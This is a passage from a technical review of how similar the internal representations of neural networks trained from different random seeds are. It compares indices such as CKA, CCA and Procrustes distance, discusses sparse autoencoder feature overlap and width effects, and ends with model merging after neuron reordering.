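The heaviest penalty presumably leaves almost no weights, so the last column is roughly the error of a map that predicts nothing. In the first two layers the map's error was much lower, and it needed only a few channels to predict each one, an average of 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the fourth layer its error was barely lower, which could mean that the networks have little in common there. But in the fifth layer the unpenalized map had a higher error than the nearly empty one. A well-fitted map can't do worse on its own training data, so the fitting may have failed. Li and colleagues raised this possibility and drew no strong conclusions about the upper three layers.

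The evidence in the SVCCA paper is thinner than later citations suggest. Raghu and colleagues compared two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and reported the result in a single appendix figure. The first and last layers were similar and the middle layers differed, in line with Li's findings. But the main text introduces SVCCA with two small networks trained from different starting weights to fit simple curves, and describes the information in their penultimate layers as nearly identical.

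The strictest criterion comes from *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, in which Liwei Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of architecture and dataset. They compared whole sets of neurons. A neuron with activations $z$ over the inputs matches a set of neurons $Y$ in the other network if some weighted sum of $Y$ comes close enough to $z$:

$$\mathrm{dist}(z,\ \mathrm{span}(Y))\le\epsilon\,\|z\|$$

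The algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers. It removes every neuron in the first layer that the remaining neurons in the second cannot reproduce, then does the same in the other direction, and repeats this until nothing changes. The similarity is the share of neurons left at the end.

Similarity scores were very low for most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and the output often scored higher. Wang's group attributed this to the shared images near the input and the shared labels near the output, and did not count it as evidence that the networks had learned similar features.

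The near-zero scores partly reflect the all-or-nothing criterion. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the other network must account for at least $1-0.5^2$, or 75%, of a neuron's squared activation. If it accounts for 70% of each neuron's squared activation, no neuron qualifies and the similarity is 0, although a linear regression would score 0.70. Discarding a neuron can also lead to further removals, because fewer neurons remain to reproduce those in the other network. Wang and colleagues asked whether their result meant that the networks were different or that their metric was unsuitable.

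All three studies gave weak and strong activity similar weight. Correlations ignore the size of a channel's activations, and Li's team also rescaled the channels before fitting the linear maps. SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps. Wang's criterion measures each neuron's error relative to the size of that neuron's activations. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so a high CKA between two seeds wouldn't contradict any of these results.

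### The layer-matching test

Trust in CKA for comparing seeds rests largely on one validation experiment. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. For each layer of one network they found the most similar layer of another, and they counted how often it was the layer in the same position. An appendix repeats the test on ten Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. In each Transformer layer they took the representation at four different points:

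| Index | Layers matched, convolutional networks | Layers matched, Transformers (lowest and highest of four points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6%–95.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9%–83.7% |
| SVCCA (squared correlations) | 15.1% | 84.7%–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0%–96.1% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 87.8%–95.3% |
| Random guessing | 11% | 8% |

The results on convolutional networks favored CKA. On the Transformers, however, every index passed, and both PWCCA and mean squared CCA matched more layers than linear CKA at three of the four points. CCA ignores variance in both kinds of network, so this can't alone explain its poor results in the first column.

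Differences in chance level probably explain part of this result. After flattening, the first layers of the convolutional networks have 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 neurons and the last convolutional layer has 64 × 6 × 6 = 2,304. The chance level of mean squared CCA depends on the wider of the two layers being compared. With 50,000 training images, the last convolutional layer would score 0.33 by chance against an early layer of the other network but only 0.05 against its true counterpart, which favors the wrong match. The mean CCA correlation, without squaring, identified the right layer only 1.4% of the time, far less often than guessing would, which also suggests a systematic bias. In the Transformers, all layers had the same width, so this bias was absent.

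The test could also be circular, because an index chosen for scoring networks from different seeds as similar can't then show that they are similar. Kornblith and colleagues wrote that networks trained from different starting weights should intuitively be similar, and they counted it in CKA's favor that it captures this intuition.

The matching test requires only that a layer be more similar to its counterpart than to the other layers. CKA doesn't use the order of the layers, so it could hardly have recovered that order in 99.3% of cases unless the two networks' representations changed in similar ways from layer to layer. This finding about the networks doesn't depend on intuitions about seeds.

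The 99.3% is the share of layers that CKA matched correctly, and it does not measure how similar those layers are. The test depends only on whether each layer's counterpart scores higher than the other layers. An index that scored every matching pair at 0.2 and every other pair at 0.1 would pass perfectly. Two almost identical networks could also fail if several neighboring layers within each were so alike that the index could not reliably pick out the matching one.

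The test also does not separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. Layers in a convolutional network differ in resolution and number of channels before training begins. Kornblith's group also computed CKA between untrained networks but did not report how accurately it matched their layers, so it is unclear how much of the 99.3% required learning. The evidence that training matters comes from their separate comparison of trained networks with untrained ones.

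### How much of a layer two seeds share

In a second analysis in the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues measured the amount of agreement directly. They multiplied each principal component $u$ of a layer in network A by network B's Gram matrix, $YY^{\top}$. If B has the same component with the same variance, the product points in the same direction as $u$ and is scaled by the same factor as under A's own Gram matrix. If B shares nothing with A along $u$, the product is short or points in a different direction.

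The largest components of the two networks matched well, but the match covered far fewer dimensions than the layer has. In the 64-neuron penultimate layer, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

This match with the number of classes suggests that much of the agreement comes from the labels. Two networks that sort the same images into the same ten classes have to separate those classes, and they do so in the last layers. But this can't explain all of the agreement, because Kornblith's group also computed CKA separately within each class, using a slightly larger kind of network, and found values similar to those for all images together. Differences between class averages don't affect the within-class values, so the networks also agree on how images of the same class differ from one another. Some of that variation may still run along the same few directions,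 for instance when one truck looks more like a car than another truck does.

Two researchers using different similarity indices could correctly calculate that the same two layers are practically identical or mostly different. Suppose two 64-dimensional layers share ten components with a variance of 10 each, and each layer also has 54 components of its own with a variance of 0.1 each. The shared components then hold 95% of the variance. Linear CKA is 0.999 and Procrustes similarity is 0.95, but mean squared CCA is 10/64, or 0.16. SVCCA must keep 54 of the 64 components to reach 99% of the variance, so it scores 10/54, or 0.19.

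### Comparing a change of seed with a change of layer

Ding and colleagues looked for a common scale that works for every index. They used BERT, a Transformer language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons, and compared five pairs of models that differed only in the seed used for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. For each index, they compared the distance between corresponding layers of two models trained from different seeds with the distance between different layers of one model.

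Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of a network trained from a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the two copies of layer 7 were closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance fell in between, with a change of seed equivalent to moving about four or five layers.

The likely reason is that minor components persist from layer to layer within a network but differ between seeds. BERT has skip connections, so minor components that arose from the random starting weights can pass through many layers. CCA-based indices give these components much more weight than CKA does, so they make layers of the same network look similar and networks trained from different seeds look different.

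Next, Ding's group tested whether each index responds to a loss of information. They deleted the principal components of a layer one after another, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the damaged layer and the original. They also trained a linear probe on what was left, to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. For the last layer of BERT, the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows the point at which the distance first exceeded the distance between two seeds:

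| Index | Components deleted | Components left, out of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | about 345 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

The layer had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance by the time the damage lowered CKA more than a change of seed does. Two layers can therefore have a CKA as high as the one between two seeds while agreeing on only about 23 directions, and those directions can leave out much of what a probe needs. Each seed supports the probe about equally well, so a second seed must still hold that information somewhere.

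The deletion test also depends on its threshold, which is the distance between seeds as measured by each index. The table therefore reflects both an index's sensitivity to deletion and the distance it measures between seeds. Treating smaller distances as negligible also assumes that differences between seeds are unimportant, which Ding and colleagues went on to question.

### Whether the differences between seeds affect behavior

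To compare the indices more rigorously, Ding et al. collected sets of models or layers that differed in a known way and measured each one's accuracy on a task. They took the most accurate one as the reference, then calculated the rank correlation between each one's distance from the reference, as measured by the index, and its shortfall in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that distance and shortfall ranked the models or layers in exactly the same order.

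| What varied | Task | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
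| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet: training seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet: training seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet: training seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

(PWCCA has no values for the ResNets because the layers had more neurons than there were images. For the corrupted images, the paper's summary table has two columns swapped, and the values here follow its appendix.)

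CKA did best when the representations differed mainly in depth, and PWCCA did best when they differed mainly in deleted components, as the earlier tests would suggest. Procrustes distance was always close to the best index in these cases. However, a high correlation in the first two rows is weak evidence about seeds, because depth affected the probes much more than the seed did.

In the fourth row's test, only the fine-tuning seed varies. All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and were then trained further (fine-tuned) to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary examples, but on sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three indices partly predicted this spread from the representations of ordinary sentences alone. Some of the differences between seeds are therefore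 more than noise, and an index that is insensitive to them misses something that affects behavior.

In the appendix's layer-by-layer results, the three indices did about equally well in layers 6 and 7, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.66. In the last layer, PWCCA reached 0.574 and Procrustes distance 0.465, while CKA fell to 0.192. When Ding's group resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty, CKA was reliably worse than the other two only in layers 8 to 12. A plausible explanation is that the largest components in the upper layers separate the possible answers, which every model has learned to do on ordinary examples. The differences between models on misleading examples would then lie in smaller components, to which CKA gives little weight.

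On the antonym, number and corrupted-image tests, every index failed or came close to failing. The 100 ResNets had an average test accuracy of 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but their accuracies on noisy or low-contrast images differed widely. No index computed on the clean images predicted which networks would do well on the corrupted ones. Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures: the spread in accuracy was smaller than in the word-overlap test, and it may be harder to account for both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds at once. A high similarity score between networks trained from two seeds does not guarantee that they will behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

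### Large shared directions, smaller differences

These results support both positions. Networks trained from different seeds agree on the directions that carry most of the variance but differ along many minor ones. The agreement shows up in CKA and the differences in CCA.

Others cite Raghu and colleagues' SVCCA paper as evidence that networks trained from different seeds are dissimilar, but its experiments also contain evidence that the directions such networks share account for most of their accuracy on familiar inputs. Raghu and colleagues took two networks with different starting weights and used SVCCA to find the leading shared directions in a layer of 512 neurons. They then restricted the layer's output to the first 25 of those directions, without retraining, and the network kept nearly all of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Keeping randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, required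 far more than 25 to match that accuracy.

Whether the remaining directions matter depends on the task. They contributed little to ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy. In BERT, deleting the smallest 55% of the components lowered the sentiment score by five points, and deleting 85% lowered it by ten. The upper-layer differences that have little effect on CKA were among the better predictors of success on the misleading sentences.

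The claim that networks trained from different seeds learn similar representations holds for the dominant directions of the representations in networks of ordinary size. It may fail in very wide or very deep networks, where blocks of similar layers can be specific to one seed. Agreement between seeds also changes with width. Model stitching, which connects the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, can test more directly whether what the networks share is enough for the upper layers to perform the task.

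### Seeds in language models

Most early experiments used small image classifiers. Since 2025, researchers have been able to study seeds in language models on a larger scale, but they often measure something other than representational similarity. These studies also differ in what they vary when they change the "seed".

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, an open family of language models, to ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were combined into training batches. Accuracy was consistent across seeds at each model size, except in two runs of the largest model, where training error jumped suddenly. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and named entities, also gave stable results.

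The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal's group compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If every question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of the questions.

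The paper concludes that representations remain similar across seeds, but its evidence is indirect. Stable probe results show that the same linguistic information is available in every run, but it could be arranged differently in each, because the researchers trained a new probe for each run. Their only geometric measure, the angle between the subspaces that successive probes use, compares checkpoints of the same run rather than different seeds.

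Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next token. They found that the models begin with nearly uniform predictions, then converge sharply, diverge sharply, and slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones never reconverge. Predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" converge faster and more reliably than those for rare tokens and content words. As in the PolyPythias runs, agreement was higher early in training than somewhat later. The result of comparing seeds can therefore depend on the stage of training and the size of the model.

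*Logic Before Language* (2026) uses CKA to study three seeds of a language model. Each was trained on 10 billion tokens after Transformer layers were transferred from an earlier stage of training on formal logic. The researchers computed a CKA map of the layers within each network, then compared the maps across seeds. In one variant of the model, the entries differed by an average of 0.0138 between seeds, and the maps had a correlation of 0.9955.

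Similar internal CKA maps show that representations change with depth in a similar way in both networks, but not that the networks represent the inputs alike. If a second network gave each input the activations that the first network gives to some other input, with the same reshuffling in every layer, the two maps would be identical, because the reshuffling affects both layers in any comparison equally. Yet CKA between the two networks would fall to the chance level. To find out whether two seeds represent the inputs alike, researchers have to compute CKA between the networks.

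*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of a small language model by plotting how groups of tokens separate during training. The large-scale structure was much the same in all four, but a cluster of tokens split off from the main body at a certain stage in the first two seeds and not in the other two. The researchers examined only one seed closely and do not know the cause.

Changing only the fine-tuning seed is a milder test, because both networks start from the same pretrained weights. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a vision model to recognize bird species with a different seed changed some of the visual concepts it used. The average similarity between the two versions was still about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for models with different kinds of pretraining. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining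 determines most of a representation, but it provides little evidence about networks whose seeds differ from the start of training.

### Features that differ between runs

Sparse autoencoders are small networks commonly used to break a language model's representations into interpretable parts. They learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and often try to describe each one in words, such as "percentage signs after numbers".

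In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same text in the same order, varying only the autoencoders' starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the weights that write it back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. In Pythia 160M, with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 42% were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

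Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so they were not simply failures. The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, and higher after longer training and for an older type of autoencoder that penalizes the total size of the feature activations. These differences may explain why earlier studies were more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reports that its training runs were robust to the seed, which in that study set both the autoencoder's starting weights and the text samples. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work found an overlap of more than 90% in GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries and the older method.

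Each comparison used a single language model and varied the seed of the autoencoders, so the 30% is not evidence that language models trained from different seeds learn different features. The result does provide a baseline for comparisons between models. If two autoencoders trained on the same network share only 30% to 42% of their features, a similar overlap between two networks would be no evidence that the networks themselves differ.

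Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that do not recur. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

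Many of the unstable features still reflected a structure that recurred across runs. On an artificial dataset where the correct answer was known, different autoencoders recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features. Li's team had found the same pattern among the channels of image classifiers. Comparisons that match features one by one will therefore understate the agreement between runs, both for autoencoders and for the networks they describe.

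## Wider networks and agreement between training runs

Morcos et al. and Kornblith et al. both found that similarity scores between networks trained from different seeds rise with width. Learning is only one possible reason, because the chance level of an index can also rise with width, and wide layers with random weights already resemble each other.

### The two experiments

Morcos's group followed up on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because they are likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. If so, two large networks are more likely than two small ones to contain the same lucky subnetwork, and so to end up alike. The group multiplied the number of filters in every layer of an 11-layer convolutional network by one of 13 factors, from 0.25 to 7. Kornblith's group used a simpler design with eight convolutional layers, all with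 the same number of channels.

| | Morcos and colleagues | Kornblith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks per width | 5 (10 pairs) | 10 (45 pairs) |
| Range of widths | 128 to 3,584 filters in the final convolutional layer | 4 to 4,096 channels in every layer |
| Images | CIFAR-10 training images | 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images |
| Neurons compared | 128 random filters from the final layer, averaged over positions | whole layers |
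| Index | PWCCA | linear CKA, ordinary estimator |

PWCCA distance fell steadily as the networks got wider. It also had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance might predict accuracy without a validation set. But width changes both quantities, so this correlation doesn't show that networks of the same width are more accurate when they agree more.

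In the other experiment, CKA approached 1 as width increased, and it levelled off at smaller widths for the early layers than for the later ones. Kornblith's group also noticed that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network.

### How much of the rise could be chance

Chance can't explain the trend in PWCCA, because Morcos's group compared 128 filters at every width. Two unrelated sets of 128 filters would score about 0.04 on all 50,000 training images and about 0.2 on 2,000 images, whatever the network's width. As the team pointed out, the sampling should even work against the trend. The 128 filters are the whole layer in the narrowest network but less than 4% of the layer in the widest, where two samples can easily miss features that the full layers have in common.

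Measuring agreement on training images is a bigger weakness. In a related experiment, the same team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and the networks' outputs agreed on the training images, which they had memorized, but not on test images. The final convolutional layer is close to the output, so wider networks might agree there partly because they fit the training labels more closely.

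For the CKA result, the chance level is harder to pin down. Kornblith's group give the formula for the ordinary estimator, but they don't state the effective dimensionality of the layers or whether they flattened the image positions. The paper therefore doesn't settle how large the bias was, though it is possible to put limits on it. Suppose that two layers have the same effective dimensionality $D$, and that their CKA would be $c$ with unlimited images. With $n$ images, the ordinary estimator gives approximately

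$$\mathrm{CKA}_n\approx c+(1-c)\,\frac{D}{n+D}$$

The fraction on the right is the chance level. The table shows what happens with 10,000 images if the true value is 0.6:

| Effective dimensionality | Chance level | Score when the true CKA is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 4,096 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 90,000 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The networks end by averaging each channel over all positions, which leaves at most 4,096 neurons. Even if all of them varied independently and equally, bias would lift a true CKA of 0.6 only to 0.72, so it can't account for scores near 1 in the final layer. The limit is much higher in early layers, where 4,096 channels on a 32 × 32 grid give about 4.2 million neurons after flattening. Even so, such a layer's effective dimensionality would have to reach tens of thousands to produce the observed scores by chance.

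Chance probably contributed little to the rise in CKA. In the wide ResNets that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a single component held most of the variance in many layers, which puts the effective dimensionality of those layers below 4. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with the debiased estimator to be sure.

### Why wide networks agree before training

Consider the first hidden layer of an untrained network. It has $N$ neurons, and neuron $j$ has random weights $w_j$. The entry of the Gram matrix for inputs $x$ and $x'$, divided by the width, is

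$$K_N(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x')$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function that each neuron applies. This is an average of $N$ independent random terms, so it settles on a fixed value as $N$ grows, with a random error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. The fixed value depends on the inputs, on $\phi$ and on the distribution of the weights, but not on the seed. Theorists call the resulting table of values a kernel. The next layer starts from nearly the same Gram matrix in both networks, and the argument repeats. Since CKA compares Gram matrices, it approaches 1 for two sufficiently wide networks that have learned nothing.

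For a layer without the nonlinear function, the expected score has a simple form. If two such layers have independent random weights and receive the same input, with effective dimensionality $D_{\text{in}}$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{N}{N+D_{\text{in}}}$$

The calculation is the same as for the chance level, except that the effective dimensionality of the input replaces the number of images. If $D_{\text{in}}$ is 10, CKA is 0.29 at a width of 4, 0.86 at a width of 64 and 0.998 at a width of 4,096. An untrained layer could produce much the same curve as the trained networks did. Neither debiasing nor a comparison with shuffled images would remove this agreement, because the two layers really do arrange the inputs in the same way. The random errors also add up from layer to layer, so later layers need more width to reach the same score, and the trained layers levelled off in that order.

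Isolating the effect of training would require the same curve for untrained networks. Kornblith's group compared untrained networks from different seeds, but only in networks that varied in depth and used a fixed set of widths.

Kornblith and colleagues generally found that networks of equal width scored higher with each other than with the widest network, which suggests that training contributed something. If each narrow network had the widest network's Gram matrix plus random errors that differ between seeds, the reverse would be true. Two narrow networks would differ by two sets of errors, and a narrow network and the widest by only one, so the score between two narrow networks would be roughly the square of the score between either of them and the widest, for example 0.81 against 0.90. Narrow networks must therefore share something that the widest network lacks, and random starting weights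 don't explain it.

Morcos and colleagues also argued from the theory of infinitely wide networks that the CCA distance should go to zero as the number of neurons grows. In that theory, each neuron's activations are a random draw from one common distribution (a Gaussian process). The argument holds when whole layers are compared, but they compared 128 filters at every width. Those filters amount to 128 draws each time, so the theory predicts little change with width in their experiment. The trend they found is more likely to come from training.

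### Agreement on learned features

Very wide networks can agree after training for two opposite reasons: they may have learned the same features, or they may have kept their random ones. Which of these happens depends on how the network's output and learning rate scale with width, as Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, explain. Write the output of a network whose last hidden layer has $N$ neurons as

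$$f=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\,w\cdot\phi(h)$$

where $h$ holds the inputs to the neurons of that layer, $w$ is the vector of output weights and $\alpha$ is a constant. For the output to change at the same speed at every width, the learning rate has to be $\eta_0/\alpha^2$, where $\eta_0$ doesn't depend on the width. The hidden layers then change at a speed of about $\eta_0/(\alpha\sqrt N)$.

In the standard setting, $\alpha$ is 1, and this speed falls toward zero as the network gets wider. An infinitely wide network then keeps its initial features and only learns how to combine them. Two such networks agree because neither has learned any features. Setting $\alpha=1/\sqrt N$, which is one form of the maximal update parameterization (μP), makes the speed independent of width. For μP networks, theory predicts that the Gram matrices after training don't depend on the starting weights either.

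Vyas and colleagues tested this on networks of practical size. One set consisted of ResNets trained on CIFAR-5M, a collection of 5 million CIFAR-like images, with each image shown once. Before training, the inputs to the neurons in the last block followed a bell curve. Afterwards they no longer did, so the networks had clearly learned something, yet the new distribution was nearly the same at different widths. CKA with the widest network also increased with width. How wide a network had to be depended on the task:

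| Task | Width at which networks behaved almost alike | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M images | 128 | one pass through the data |
| ImageNet photographs | about 512 | four passes, with heavily altered copies |
| Wikitext-103, predicting masked words | about 4,000 | one pass |

On the two harder tasks, narrow networks diverged from wide ones as training went on, so networks trained for longer need to be wider to agree.

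The results from Vyas's group are better evidence about width than about seeds, because the group averaged the Gram matrices over networks with different starting weights before comparing widths, which removes much of the variation between individual runs. The group did measure that variation in the networks' outputs, where it shrank in inverse proportion to width. But the networks in each ensemble saw the same examples in the same order, so the comparison left out the effect of data order, which usually changes with the seed.

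They also found that averaging the outputs of many narrow networks gave worse results than using a single wide network. Narrow networks therefore differ from wide ones systematically as well as randomly, which fits the pattern in Kornblith's CKA scores.

The agreement was weaker when the networks saw the same images repeatedly. With 200,000 images, performance on the training data no longer converged as width increased, although performance on test data did. With 50,000 images and half of the labels wrong, differences between widths remained on test data too. The parameterization also mattered. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without μP, wider versions learned more slowly, and their kernels matched the task less well. The experiments of 2018 and 2019 predate μP, so these results may not explain their findings.

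### What calibration leaves of convergence with scale

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which extends the idea of convergence beyond width. It holds that as models grow, their representations become more alike, even across different kinds of data such as images and text, because they approach a common statistical model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from two statistical effects.

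One is that the chance level rises with width. They prove that if the number of images is fixed and the layers keep getting wider, ordinary CKA approaches 1 whatever the true similarity. The inflation formula gives the same result when $D$ grows without limit. Like their result for unrelated layers, the proof assumes that effective dimensionality grows with width, which may not hold in a trained network. To check real models, they compared vision transformers of different widths within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on 1,024 images. The score that a pair had to exceed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

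The other effect comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they search, the higher the best score will be by luck. If $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures its spread and $M$ is the number of layer pairs, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two models with 48 layers have 2,304, which raises this allowance for luck by about a quarter. In a simulation with layers of pure noise, the highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects reinforce each other.

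The proposed correction puts the whole analysis through a shuffling test:

1. Compute the number to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one model, using the same shuffle for all of its layers. Then recompute every pair and take the highest score again.
3. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
4. Pool the shuffled scores with the real one, and find the threshold $\tau$ that marks the top 5%.
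5. Subtract the threshold from the real score $s$ and rescale, so that perfect similarity remains 1 and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For a single pair of layers, $\tau$ is slightly above the chance level, and the last step almost exactly reverses the inflation formula. When the result is a maximum, the maximum must be recomputed after each shuffle, because correcting each pair separately and then picking the best still gave inflated scores in the simulation.

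Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. They measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability. Besides the usual indices, they used mutual nearest neighbors, the share of each input's $k$ closest neighbors that two models have in common. For $n$ inputs, its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 here for ten neighbors and doesn't depend on width.

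| Index | Correlation with capability, before | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA, 48 of the pairs | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity, 48 of the pairs | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The paper lists the second row under the older name, RV coefficient.)

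The trend mostly disappeared for indices that depend on the overall arrangement of the inputs, although a correlation of 0.45 remained, but it persisted for indices based on nearest neighbors. The two rows for linear CKA show how much the figures depend on which models are included. Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration. Debiasing corrects for width but not for picking the best layers, which may be why the rest of the trend disappeared only after calibration.

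These correlations describe how similarity changes with scale, not how much similarity there is. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of index, most of them with a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. So the vision and language models share some overall structure, but there is little evidence that it increases with scale. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbors does increase. The models didn't agree on how close those neighbors are. A version of CKA that counts only very small distances found no similarity beyond chance for many of the pairs. The team saw the same split between global and local indices when they compared video models with language models.

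Gröger's group note that similarity has no true scale, so they can report whether there is evidence of convergence but can't prove or disprove it. They also note that shuffling assumes the inputs are interchangeable, which is not true of grouped data. They leave open why neighborhoods converge when the overall geometry does not.

Their results don't overturn the width findings for networks trained from different seeds. They compared models trained on different data with different objectives, and used only 1,024 inputs for representations with up to 8,192 dimensions. Kornblith's group used about ten times as many images.

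Calibration also does not remove the agreement between random wide layers. In one of Gröger's experiments, unrelated random networks received the same random inputs, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero as the layers got wider. But by the formula for linear layers, this result is possible only if the inputs have far more effective dimensions than the layers have neurons. In a wide image classifier, the reverse is more likely.

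### Merging networks after matching their neurons

Whether two networks can be merged provides evidence that involves no similarity index at all. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks normally gives a network that performs badly, because their neurons are in different orders. So researchers first reorder the neurons of network B to match those of network A. Then they move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss, a measure of the network's errors, along the way:

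$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le t\le1}\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B'\big)-(1-t)L(\theta_A)-tL(\theta_B')\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta_A$ holds the weights of A, and $\theta_B'$ holds the reordered weights of B. A barrier of zero means every mixture of the two networks works about as well as the originals.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering would remove the barrier between most networks trained in the same way. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa tested how this depends on width, using two kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. A barrier remained at the standard width, but it fell to zero as the networks got wider. One of the two, a ResNet, had to be 32 times the standard width to reach zero, according to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023).

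The theory that Vyas and colleagues tested offers an explanation. In a very wide network trained with μP, the neurons of a layer behave like independent draws from a distribution that doesn't depend on the seed. If this is right, wide networks learn the same population of features, and each neuron's best match in another network gets closer as width increases. Width alone might also lower the barrier, so confirming that the matching matters would require averaging equally wide networks without reordering their neurons.

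A failed merger is harder to interpret. Ainsworth's team suggest that their method may have missed the right ordering in narrow networks, or that these networks are related by something other than a reordering. The second explanation would fit Li and colleagues' finding that networks share small subspaces but not the individual directions within them.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that even when merging succeeds, most of the evidence concerns only one pair of networks at a time. Network B may need one ordering of its neurons to merge with A and another to merge with C. If all the networks had learned the same features, a single ordering of each should work for the whole group. In tests with three networks, the barriers fell as width increased, which the paper describes as the first evidence that such a shared set of orderings may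 be possible.

### Very wide ResNets that disagree

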